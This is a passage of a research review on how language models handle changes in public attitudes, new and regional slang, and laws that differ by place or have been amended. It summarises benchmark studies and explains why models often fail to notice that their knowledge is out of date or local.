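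The studies mostly measure different things. An average can favour the newest survey even when an older one is the best match for many individual countries, and Daryani and colleagues found this. Claude's answers were closest to the newest survey for 36% of countries, GPT-5.5's for 42%, Gemini's for 56% and Qwen's for 58%. A random choice among the available surveys would pick the newest for about 30%. On average, the best-matching survey was 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the newest one. This lag is partly due to the method, because there is no later survey for a model to match, so any error can only make it look out of date.

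Saha and colleagues made a similar comparison with chance for Llama-3.3-70B. Where two surveys were available, the model's answers were closer to the newer one 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. With three or more, they were closest to the newest 36% of the time, compared with 31%. Undated answers therefore seem to lean towards recent opinion, but too weakly for a user to rely on getting it for any particular country and question.

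The result from Liu and colleagues also applies only to countries that a model already matched about as well as the average of human opinion did. They selected these countries using the newest survey wave, which could favour that wave in the comparison.

A model's answers might also resemble recent surveys even if its knowledge is out of date. Three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries too far towards self-expression. Most countries have been moving in that direction, so a constant bias towards it would make a model's answers look recent, but it would mislead users about countries that have moved back.

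### Does naming the year help?

On average, naming the year in the question does almost nothing to make models' answers more accurate. Saha and colleagues compared each model's answers, with and without the year in the question, against the survey for that year. Naming the year improved 20% to 44% of answers and worsened 25% to 44%, depending on the model and on whether the year was the older or newer of the two. The rest stayed equally accurate, usually because the model gave the same estimate both times.

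When opinion had changed very strongly, naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. GPT-5.4 improved on 64% of these questions and got worse on 29%. Naming the newer year made little difference, however much opinion had changed.

Daryani and colleagues also found that naming the year of the latest survey moved models' estimates, on average, less than 0.01 units towards or away from the surveyed position. They note that the models may still hold information about change that a date alone doesn't bring out. But adding "in 2026" to a question about current attitudes probably won't make the answer more up to date.

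### Change after the training cutoff, and changes in manners

None of these three studies directly tests how well models handle attitudes that change after their training cutoff. Large international surveys are slow and infrequent. The newest data in *ChronoCulture* come from 2022, and the next WVS wave had not appeared when Saha and colleagues wrote. Most of the models tested could have learned about the changes from their training text, so their errors show how poorly they represent changes that were already documented. They may do worse on changes too recent to appear in that text.

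A direct test would compare models' answers with surveys taken before and after their training cutoffs. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, designed such a comparison using several years of surveys of cybersecurity staff. They study professional practice, but the same design would work for social attitudes.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used predictions that models had made almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine model set-ups overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris, typically predicting about 60%, or 10 to 15 points above the polls. Versions with internet access were not consistently better. Opinions of a candidate can change within weeks, so these results are weak evidence of how models handle slower changes in values.

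Attitudes are also different from manners. A survey can show that more people accept divorce, but not what to say to a friend who is getting one. Saha and colleagues say their test leaves out everyday customs, and the Inglehart–Welzel map includes hardly any. The global survey of everyday norms has comparison data from twenty years earlier, so researchers could probably build a similar test for behaviour such as swearing or using a phone around other people.

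National averages can also hide change. If young people become more accepting of something while older people become less so, the average may stay the same. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) uses successive WVS waves to model how the values of particular demographic groups change. An assistant may need that detail, because someone worried about offending a grandmother needs to know what her generation thinks.

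## How well do models handle new and regional slang?

Models know few of the words that appeared near or after their training cutoff, although one example sentence often helps them work out the meaning. When a familiar word has an unfamiliar sense, a model can give the usual meaning with no sign that anything is wrong. Researchers have tested new words thoroughly, new meanings of old words much less, and regional differences in meaning hardly at all.

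### Three kinds of slang problem

Some slang words are new in form, such as "doomscrolling", which means spending too much time reading bad news online. Another is the Korean word *hokangseu*, which joins parts of "hotel" and the French *vacances* and means a short holiday in a hotel near home.

In other cases, an old word gains a new meaning. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026) lists six senses of "salty", which can describe soup, an experienced sailor, crude language or, more recently, an irritated person.

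A word can also mean different things to different groups at the same time. "Pissed" usually means drunk in Britain and angry in the United States. A grandmother who calls a comedian salty may mean the jokes are crude, while her grandson may mean the comedian is bitter.

A newly coined word gives a model some warning that it is unfamiliar, because the model has to split it into more fragments than usual and predicts the surrounding text poorly. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) found both effects most strongly for entirely new words, whereas old words with new meanings led models to give literal definitions and translations. The spelling of "salty", for example, gives no sign that the model is missing a meaning, and the old meaning often makes sense in the sentence. When a word's meaning varies by region or age group, each meaning is correct for some speakers, so only information about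 the speaker can show which one is meant.

### How researchers collect and date new words

Zheng and colleagues collected 2,505 English words and phrases that became popular between about 2020 and 2023. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and commercial translation services to translate 100 sentences containing such words into Chinese, and 34% to 47% of the translations were correct. When they replaced each new word with a common one that also fitted, 67% to 73% were correct. GPT-4 passed every test of understanding for 64 of the new words, yet it translated only 53% of the sentences containing them well.

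Deng and colleagues published NewTerm, another English test, in the same year. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes it as a set of 600 terms, with 300 more added from dictionaries each year. *KoAGE* also notes that neither test reports a model's results separately for words from before and after that model's training cutoff. The words in *NEO-BENCH* are also no longer new to current models, whose training text covers 2020 to 2023.

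Two Korean benchmarks from 2026 use more recent words and models. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,785 words from annual newspaper surveys for 2020 to 2024. Software listed more than 1.6 million candidates missing from a standard dictionary, most of them misspellings or fragments, and lexicographers kept 1,269. They found another 516 by searching for phrases such as "a neologism called ...". They dated each word by its first appearance in an online archive of about 130 news outlets.

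Newspapers miss much informal slang, so Kim and colleagues also searched video comments, chat messages, forum posts and everyday conversations. A language model checked the most promising candidates against dated examples of their use, and a model from another company rechecked the doubtful cases. A human expert accepted 95.5% of a sample of 200. The researchers took the year of a word's first appearance from a published study or another dated source when one gave it, and otherwise used the earliest example they could find in the right sense. Their dates were within a year of lexicographers' dates for 90% of the words they could check. About 69% of the final 4,271 words come from published studies, including the surveys behind *KoNeoBench*, so the two benchmarks overlap.

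Both teams left out old words with new meanings because it is hard to establish when a new meaning began. Their scores therefore cover only the slang that a model can most easily recognise as unfamiliar.

### Knowing a word and learning it from a sentence

Lee and colleagues tested nine models, and GPT-5.4 did best. It chose the right word to fill a gap in a sentence 66% of the time. Its definitions scored 7.5 out of 10 when it saw only the word and 8.7 when it also saw an example sentence. Definitions of newer words scored lower, but the drop was smaller with an example sentence. Another model, Gemini, graded the definitions and gave slightly higher scores than a human expert did.

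Kim and colleagues tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. The table shows how often models gave a fully correct definition when shown only the word, how often they did so after seeing it in a sentence, and how often they chose the right word from four options to fill a gap. Each cell gives the figure for words from before the model's cutoff, then the figure for words from after it.

| Model | Word alone | With one sentence | Choice of four |
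|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5% / 19.5% | 70.0% / 41.5% | 97.8% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8% / 11.2% | 62.2% / 41.8% | 92.8% / 86.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9% / 25.8% | 71.9% / 51.8% | 98.3% / 94.6% |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 34.7% / 11.1% | 51.7% / 31.2% | 91.1% / 83.3% |

Few of the test words appeared after the newest models' cutoffs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 100% score is based on only 22 words. The multiple-choice scores also overstate what models know. Commercial models chose the right word 86% of the time when they couldn't define it, so they can often tell where a word belongs without knowing exactly what it means.

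When models did define a word from after their cutoff, they had probably worked it out from its parts. Commercial models defined 19.5% of these words when the parts made the meaning clear, but only 1.9% when the parts revealed little about it. Models' knowledge also declines before the cutoff. In a comparison of five models, each defined only 13% to 30% of the words from its cutoff year, probably because people had not yet written much about those words. Web search helped more than an example sentence did. The three models that Kim and colleagues tested with search correctly defined 11% to 23% of post-cutoff words without it and 52% to 70% with it.

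Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, gave models more context, with an average of 31 social media posts for each of 1,127 Chinese buzzwords. One example is "gutlessness fee", which people use to complain that their pay doesn't make up for what they put up with at work. The researchers could seldom tell when a buzzword first appeared. They therefore asked each model to define the word without any posts, and treated a word as unseen in training if the model failed. GPT-4 then rated the accuracy of the definitions from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average scores were:

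| What GPT-4o received | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 3.11 | 1.55 |
| Word and posts, simple request | 3.14 | 2.21 |
| Word and posts, best method | 3.75 | 2.71 |

The best method had the model write separate definitions based on clues such as the speaker's intention and the social setting, then combine them. Even so, its definitions of unseen words were less accurate than those it gave for seen words without being shown any posts. Huang and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on earlier exposure and infer new meanings poorly. But a model may fail to define a word because the word's meaning is unusually obscure, so the "unseen" group probably contains harder words as well as newer ones.

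*KoAGE* uses words with known dates and newer models, and its results support the same conclusion. Given one sentence of context, commercial models correctly defined 40% of the pre-cutoff words they couldn't define unaided, but only 26% of the post-cutoff ones. Some exposure to a word during training may therefore help even when a model can't define it unaided.

### Coining new slang

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models coin words as people do. When a model couldn't define a word, they gave it the parts people had used to build that word. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the same word 63% of the time, compared with an average of 37% for commercial models. Models usually chose the same type of construction as people, such as a blend or an abbreviation, even when they produced a different word.

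In a second test, four copies of a model chatted as members of an online community that had no word for something. Most recent commercial models usually agreed on a name, but 32% of the names across all models were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the words people had coined for the same things. The test had only 25 scenarios, and a hint about ways to form words affected the results.

When inventing slang, models also seem to favour new words over new uses of old ones. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, compared entries in the Online Slang Dictionary with slang invented by GPT-4o and Llama 3. The human slang was split fairly evenly between new words and reused old ones, while the models mostly coined new words. A model that associates slang with strange-looking words may be more likely to miss slang uses of familiar words, although Wu and Sun did not test this.

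### When a familiar word has a new meaning

*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on new meanings. Its 4,759 Chinese expressions include 850 old words with new senses, such as "fish farming" for keeping several romantic prospects at once. Models first had to define each word unaided. In a separate task, they had to pick which of four sentences containing the word used it in the new sense.

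GPT-5.1 defined 55% of the words correctly but picked the sentence with the unusual use 96% of the time. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, defined only 19% correctly and still picked the right sentence 91% of the time, so it must often have identified the unusual use without being able to define it. Models can therefore detect an unusual use when someone asks them to look for one, but users seldom do. The task may also be easier than real conversation, because a language model wrote most of the example sentences and the model being tested can compare the unusual use directly with three ordinary ones.

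New meanings of existing words are not necessarily harder for models to learn than entirely new words. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on new meanings than on new words, of which it defined 49%. However, a model that has learned only the old meaning of "fish farming" can give a fluent but wrong answer about ponds, because it lacks the cue to express uncertainty that an unfamiliar word provides.

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which such a mistake could be dangerous. "Angel shot" is a code phrase that tells a bartender a customer is unsafe and needs help, but one model described it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, served in a shot glass.

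Suppose a user writes that a friend on a first date just messaged "About to order an angel shot", and asks what is in the drink. The usual meaning of "shot" fits the context, so a model could invent a recipe and nothing in the conversation would contradict it. A good reply would be: "This may not be a drink. In some bars, ordering an angel shot tells the staff that a customer feels unsafe and needs help. I'd contact your friend or the bar now. Not every bar uses the code, so your friend could also mean a cocktail."

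This reply corrects the assumption in the question, states that the code is not universal and puts the urgent meaning first. If the friend only wanted a cocktail, the mistake leads only to an unnecessary phone call. A model that doesn't know the code could still search for the phrase instead of inventing a recipe, especially if it can estimate how likely a phrase is to have gained a new meaning.

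### Slang that belongs to a region or community

Models from Chinese companies had an advantage on Chinese slang. Kimi-K2.5 defined 68% of all the expressions in *CNeo-Bench*, while GPT-5.1 defined 51%, fewer than two DeepSeek models and an older Kimi model. The gap was wider for abbreviations such as "yyds", from the initials of a Chinese phrase meaning "forever legendary". Kimi-K2.5 defined 77% of these and GPT-5.1 defined 47%. General test results are therefore a poor guide to how well a model knows one country's slang.

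*Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven small models on 377 slang expressions from Australian and Indian English, including the Indian English "prepone", which means to move an event to an earlier time. When the models had to fill in an expression removed from an example sentence, they gave the exact expression only 2% of the time. When they could choose from four options, they were right 54% of the time for Indian expressions and 44% for Australian ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

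The 2% figure exaggerates the problem, because other words could fit many of the gaps. A common error was using a general English expression with a similar tone. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading assistants. The study also doesn't examine words like "pissed", which are common in several countries but mean different things. No published test appears to check which meaning a model chooses for such a word, or whether the speaker's age affects its choice.

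The closest evidence is about one community's slang. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, asked models to define English queer slang, including words such as "bear" and "tea" that also have everyday meanings, and checked samples of 50 definitions by hand. Given only the word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 64%, and both tended to give the everyday meaning of words like "bear". The scores rose to 100% and 90% when the models were also given an example sentence and told to answer as an expert in queer slang. Because both were added at once, the hand-checked results don't show how much the sentence helped on its own.

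Some definitions left out facts that matter for advice, such as that a word was once an insult or could still offend people when an outsider uses it. An assistant might therefore explain a word correctly, but the user could still be likely to offend someone by using it.

### Do models show doubt about a word?

No published test appears to measure how often models express doubt about slang, or whether they do so for the right words. Kim and colleagues told models to write "don't know" instead of guessing, but scored that answer as wrong and did not report how often models gave it. GPT-5.6 Sol did not give a fully correct definition for about 80% of the words that emerged after its cutoff. Those failures could be mostly "don't know" answers or mostly invented meanings, and invented meanings would be much worse for a user.

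Denitto and Savoldi don't give separate rates either, but they found that models sometimes wrote that they didn't know a term and sometimes treated it as a misspelling or made up a meaning. Llama 4 Scout often wrote that it couldn't identify a term and then worked out a correct or partly correct definition, so its stated doubt was an unreliable guide to its accuracy.

A test of whether models recognize the limits of their slang knowledge would need to include old words with new meanings. A model could learn to say "I don't know" to every strange-looking word and still be sure that an "angel shot" is a cocktail, when ordering one is a coded way to ask bar staff for help.

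## What goes wrong when the law differs by place or has changed?

When a legal question doesn't name a country, models often answer for one anyway, and the language of the question strongly affects which one. If a law changed after their training cutoff, they tend to give the old rule. They also tend to apply today's law to past events that an earlier version governs. Giving a model the legal text in force on the relevant date prevents many of these errors, but ordinary web search is less reliable.

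### Which country's law do models assume?

During the 2026 tax season, accountants in Canada reportedly had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites this case and tests how often models assume a country when the prompt doesn't name one. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Mandarin Chinese. Four of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, came from US companies, and three came from Chinese companies.

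Each model answered every topic three times: once with no added instruction, once with a request to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator then read all 2,520 answers and recorded whose rules each answer mainly used. The table combines the results for the seven models.

| Rules used | English, no instruction | English, one answer only | Chinese, no instruction | Chinese, one answer only |
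|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 0.7% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Another single place | 1.2% | 16.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Several named places | 46.2% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| No particular place | 25.5% | 8.3% | 35.5% | 42.9% |

The instruction to give one answer tripled the share of English answers based on US rules. Without it, nearly half of the English answers covered several countries. About half of the answers to questions in Chinese were based on Chinese rules, with or without the instruction. Asking for a helpful and concise answer made little difference in either language.

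All seven models used US rules more often when asked in English and Chinese rules more often when asked in Chinese, wherever their developers were based. With no added instruction, the four American models used Chinese rules for 43% of the topics posed in Chinese and fewer than 1% of those posed in English. But language is a poor guide to where someone lives. A Mandarin speaker in California who asks about overtime pay needs the rules that apply in California, and an English speaker may live in Ireland or Nigeria.

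The figures without the one-answer instruction better reflect ordinary use, but they don't count errors. The annotator gave the same label to an answer that began "In the United States" and to one that never mentioned the country. The first kind at least lets the user notice a mismatch. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer requests for information, makes this distinction. For example, it penalises an answer that presents $250,000 as the normal limit for deposit insurance, unless the answer prominently says that its information is American or tells the user to check local rules.

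The topics were also short phrases rather than questions from real users, who may mention a city, a currency or a government agency. The study covers only two languages. One person labelled all the answers, although a second person agreed on 83% of a sample of 150. Wang and Suresh did not check whether the rules in the answers were accurate or whether users would notice when an answer described the wrong country's rules. They could not tell whether the language effect came from the training text or from hidden instructions that companies add to their models.

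### Does naming the place solve the problem?

Models do much better when a question names the place, but they can still mix up the laws of several places in one answer. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China and Germany, the contract may need a guardian's approval to be valid, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it.

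When a question named only one of the three places, GPT-5.6 chose the right legal conclusion 99.6% of the time. When asked to match all three places to conclusions from a shared list, it matched all three correctly only 43.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the matching task, with 86.9%. An employer with staff in several countries could therefore get a list of real rules with some of them under the wrong country.

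The task's format may explain part of GPT-5.6's low score. When the options were ready-made sets of three conclusions, GPT-5.6 chose the right set 98.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues also kept only questions on which GPT-5.5 and two other models agreed, so it would be surprising if GPT-5.6 lacked the knowledge to answer more than half of them.

### A tenant's objection by email

An answer can name the right country and statute but still be out of date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, give the example of a tenant in Germany who receives notice on 10 February 2025 to leave their home and can't find another. On 20 February, the tenant emails the landlord to object on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it isn't a signed letter.

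Until the end of 2024, the landlord would have been right. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required the objection to be in "written form", meaning it needed a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, it has required only "text form", which is a readable statement that names the sender and is on a durable medium. An email meets this requirement, so the tenant's objection is valid in form.

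A model whose training text ends in 2024 may apply the old version of section 574b correctly and still wrongly agree with the landlord that an emailed objection is invalid. Outdated advice to send a signed letter does little harm if the tenant has not yet objected, because a letter also meets the new requirement. But a tenant who has already sent the email could be led to give up a valid objection.

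The date of the objection determines which rule applies here. If the tenant had sent the email on 20 December 2024, the old rule would have applied, even if they asked an assistant about it in 2026. An assistant therefore needs to know when the events happened as well as what the law is now.

### Laws that changed after the training cutoff

Prior and colleagues tested models on 115 questions like the tenant's, each based on a change made to German law after 1 November 2024. A language model wrote the questions from successive versions of six statutes, and legal experts rejected any that contained errors or had the same answer under both versions. The researchers chose ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 because their training cutoffs fell before that date.

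The models answered from memory, with web search, or with date-filtered retrieval. The retrieval system first found the date in the question and excluded every version of the law that was not in force then. The model named the statute that applied, and the system either selected sections by finding the passages closest in meaning to the question or had the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents. The model then answered using the full text of those sections.

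The table shows the share of answers with the right outcome, the share with fully correct reasoning, and how many of the 115 questions each model declined to answer.

| Source of law | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | Reasoning | Declined | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Reasoning | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40% | 0% | 0 | 24% | 0% | 22 |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 0 | 63% | 17% | 0 |
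| Date filter, closest passages | 83% | 50% | 1 | 87% | 51% | 0 |
| Date filter, table of contents | 83% | 46% | 2 | 83% | 50% | 2 |

Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so a coin toss would often have done better than the models did from memory. A model that confidently applies the old rule can do worse than chance, because the experts kept only questions where the old and new rules led to different results. The models were told to decline when they lacked enough information, but ChatGPT-5.1 never did so from memory. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 questions and got only 28 of the other 93 right.

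Web search helped Claude much more than ChatGPT. With it, Claude applied the right version of the law in 56% of its answers and ChatGPT in 17%. Both models did far better with the date filter, and the two ways of selecting sections gave similar results. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the filter for some of the questions. The choice of version therefore seems to matter more than the method of finding the section.

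These conditions favoured date filtering, because every question stated a date and the database contained only German law. A real user may leave out both the date and the country, leaving the system nothing to filter by. Even with the right text, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning. A language model graded the answers, but its marks closely matched those of a legal expert on a sample of 192.

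Models newer than these two, such as GPT-6 Astra, may well answer correctly that a German tenant can object by email, but they could make the same mistake about a law that changed after their own cutoffs. The web search results may be less relevant to them, since they may search more thoroughly and check the dates of what they find.

### Current law applied to past events

Training on newer text can't prevent every error caused by changes in the law, because courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened. For example, if a German police officer ordered a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking an available judge, the order was unlawful. A change that took effect on 24 August 2017 let the police order such tests themselves, so a model that knows only the current rule would wrongly call the order lawful.

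Prior and colleagues asked newer models 113 questions of this kind. From memory, ChatGPT-5.2 gave the right outcome 50% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 35%. With date-filtered sections from the table of contents, their scores rose to 73%, 44% and 81% respectively. Web search raised Claude's score to 64% but made little difference to the other two.

On a scale from 0 to 1, answers based on web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower for events before late October 2014 than for later ones. The researchers suggest that search tools tend to return current versions of statutes even when a question is about the past. Models showed no significant gap when they answered from memory or with date filtering, so the researchers describe the evidence that models themselves are biased towards newer law as mixed.

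A larger study, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), provides much stronger evidence of that preference. It used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply those statutes to many earlier events. For instance, a dispute that reaches court in 2023 may concern a loan guarantee from 2016. The researchers gave nine models samples of the facts and claims from these cases and asked which legal provisions applied.

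An answer scored well only if it named the same provisions as the court, in the same version. All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under the older laws. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the new Code where an older law governed. The dataset contains equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases by design, so these results don't show how often real users would encounter the problem.

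The models usually had the knowledge they needed. They identified whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time, and correctly answered more than 80% of questions about when the Code applies to earlier events. Reminding them to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied retroactively, without identifying the correct version, also raised scores on old-law cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13–15% to 47–50%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 1–3% to 10–13%.

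Models also seem better at checking a version of a law than at recalling one. In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash named the version of a Chinese statute in force on a given date 61% of the time, the best result among eight models. When asked whether a particular version was in force on a given date, it was right 93% of the time. The second task is easier to get right by guessing, but an assistant that can't recall the right version may still be able to reject a wrong one it finds online.

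### How often the law changes and what the wrong version costs

Changes in the law affect a large share of past cases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite at least one provision that lawmakers have since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions date only from 2016. Some of the Supreme Court decisions date back to 1935, but age is not the whole explanation, because in half of the cases from the 2010s a cited section changed within five years.

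Many of these changes would not affect the result. For example, a 2025 amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property after divorce, but kept the shares equal. Other amendments reverse it. In 2014, a Thai court held that a woman could not inherit her sister's social security payment because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added siblings, so a model that used the current text answered that she could inherit.

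To measure the effect of such mistakes, the researchers tested 13 models on 1,670 cases. They gave each model the sections the court had relied on, in either the version from the date of the decision or the current version. Other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the marking rules of the Thai bar examination. The table shows how much lower the scores were with the current version.

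| What happened to the law after the decision | Cases | Average loss with the current version |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| New wording, same rule | 331 | 0.00 |
| Changed rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed law | 424 | 0.79 |

Models received no current text for repealed laws, because none existed. The average losses are modest, partly because these models often reasoned poorly even with the right text. The best scored only 5.75 out of 10, and stronger models generally lost more from reading the wrong version. The effect is larger on the German questions because the researchers selected amendments that change the answer, whereas the Thai cases come from actual disputes. The Thai results are probably a better guide to the average loss, and the German results to the loss when an amendment decides the case.

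A correct section number does not show that a model used the right version of the law. When an amendment had changed the rule, models that read the current text cited nearly the same sections as models that read the old text. A user who looked up the citation would find the section, and might find that its current text supported the model's answer.

The newest models can recall far more Thai law. In the researchers' ranking of 33 models in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 when it could search the law in force at the time of each case. It invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory. But the ranking did not test models with the current text of the law, so it can't show how much lower the strongest models would score if they read the wrong version.

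Tests of legal knowledge can also become out of date, and a model could then lose marks for giving the current rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes at least sometimes in their answer keys, but only ten date every question and nine record which version of the law an answer relies on. In their own earlier benchmark, 2.3% of the citations were out of date after two years, including one to a rule on the age of marriage.

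Tests of whether a model applied the right version of the law are rare and recent. The audit overstates this when it concludes that none of the 53 benchmarks grades models on the version, because it includes the studies by Prior and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, which both do. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test based on Korean law, also criticises most legal benchmarks for assuming that the governing rule is fixed.

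Courts can also change the law without a new statute, by overruling an earlier decision. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether five models could identify which earlier decisions a US Supreme Court opinion had overruled, given its full text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a complete answer 73% of the time. GPT-5 was right for 82% of opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, although the older group contained just 17 cases. These models are more than a year old, but their errors show that a model can misread a change in the law even when given the right document.

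### When practice departs from the written law

Even an accurate account of the written law may not tell a user what will happen in practice. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-5 with 61 US federal judges who had taken part in an earlier experiment. In the imaginary case, a woman was injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which would limit the award to $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no limit.

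Some judges imagined that they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where an accident happened. Others imagined that they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the closest connection to the case. For the experiment, this was meant to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, but the judges did so only 52% of the time.

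An assistant that reasoned like GPT-5 could therefore explain the law accurately but be far too confident about what a judge would decide. Some of the judges' departures may have been legitimate, since South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion. The experiment also used a single imaginary case, so it can't show how often real courts depart from the written law.

Models don't always follow formal legal doctrine. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that when models judged whether someone had been careless, they gave more weight to what people usually do than to the costs and benefits of taking more care. Ordinary people do the same, but legal textbooks emphasise costs and benefits. A user who asks whether some behaviour is "reasonable" might therefore get an answer based on common practice and mistake it for the legal standard.

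Neither study covers enforcement, which often matters more to a traveller than how a judge would rule. Police in one city may ignore people who drink in a park, while police in another fine them under an identical rule. An assistant can't learn this difference from the statute, even from an up-to-date copy.

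## Why do models often fail to notice the problem?

Models often lack any signal that what they have learned is old or local. They have no single estimate of the current year, their knowledge of different sources ends at different times, and they can infer where a user lives but fail to use that information in the answer. Researchers have tested these three faults fairly directly, although mostly in small or older models. There is weaker support for two other explanations, that text rarely mentions which place it describes and that post-training rewards direct answers.

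### Two notions of the current year

To suspect that a rule is out of date, a model needs some idea of how much time has passed since people wrote about it. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that models have at least two notions of the current year, and that changing one can leave the other unchanged.

The stated year is the one a model gives when someone asks. The researchers asked in ten ways, such as requesting a story that starts with the current year, and averaged the replies. The implied year comes from grammar. They gave the model the words "In 1960 there" and measured how likely it was to continue with "was" or "were" rather than "is", "are" or "will". They repeated this for other years, and took the implied year to be the first year y for which:

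P(past tense | y) < P(present or future tense | y)

In 13 models that had been through pretraining only, including Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 2 7B, the implied year differed from the end of the training text by about ten months on average. The stated year became consistent later. Before post-training, Olmo 2 1B produced widely scattered years across the ten prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, it produced 2023, the year its training text ended, for all ten.

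The researchers then added "The current year is ..." to the model's standing instructions, trying each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The table shows how often each notion of the year matched the instruction exactly.

| Model | Stated year matched | Implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B, fine-tuned with such an instruction | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
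| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The two notions seem to rely on different processes inside the model. Pretraining text contains many sentences that pair a year with a verb, and the model learns the link between them much as it learns a fact. The researchers could make Olmo 2 7B choose the tense that suited a different year by swapping one component of its internal activity at the position of the year in the text. They found no comparably consistent process behind the stated year, which a model can read from its instructions. Editing the model's parameters could change either notion, but no single edit changed both.

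Most of the 351 years were far from the present, but an assistant usually needs to move forward by only a year or two. The paper lists separate results for eight target years for Olmo 2 1B. The implied year matched the instruction for 2029, was three years off for 2017, and was 200 years off for 2223. A model's failure to write as if it were 2223 is weak evidence that it can't adjust from 2025 to 2026.

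The study also did not test whether the implied year affects advice. Its result may help explain why Saha and colleagues found that adding a year to a question about attitudes rarely made the answer more accurate, but nobody has shown that the two results have the same cause.

In another test, closer to everyday advice, van Adrichem and colleagues asked Olmo 2 models about 18 facts that change regularly, such as which city hosted the most recent Winter Olympics. A model that names Pyeongchang, the 2018 host, is answering as if the 2022 Games had not happened. The pretrained models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training text 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. The usual tip is a similar kind of fact, because older figures remain in the training text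 after new ones replace them. A model could therefore state the right year and still give the tip from ten years earlier.

### Knowledge that ends at different times

Developers usually publish one training cutoff for each model, but a model's knowledge of one source can be years older than its knowledge of another. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who seeks tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

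Researchers measured how far a model's knowledge can lag behind its newest training data. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023, calculated how well a model predicted the text of each version, and took the best-predicted month as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019.

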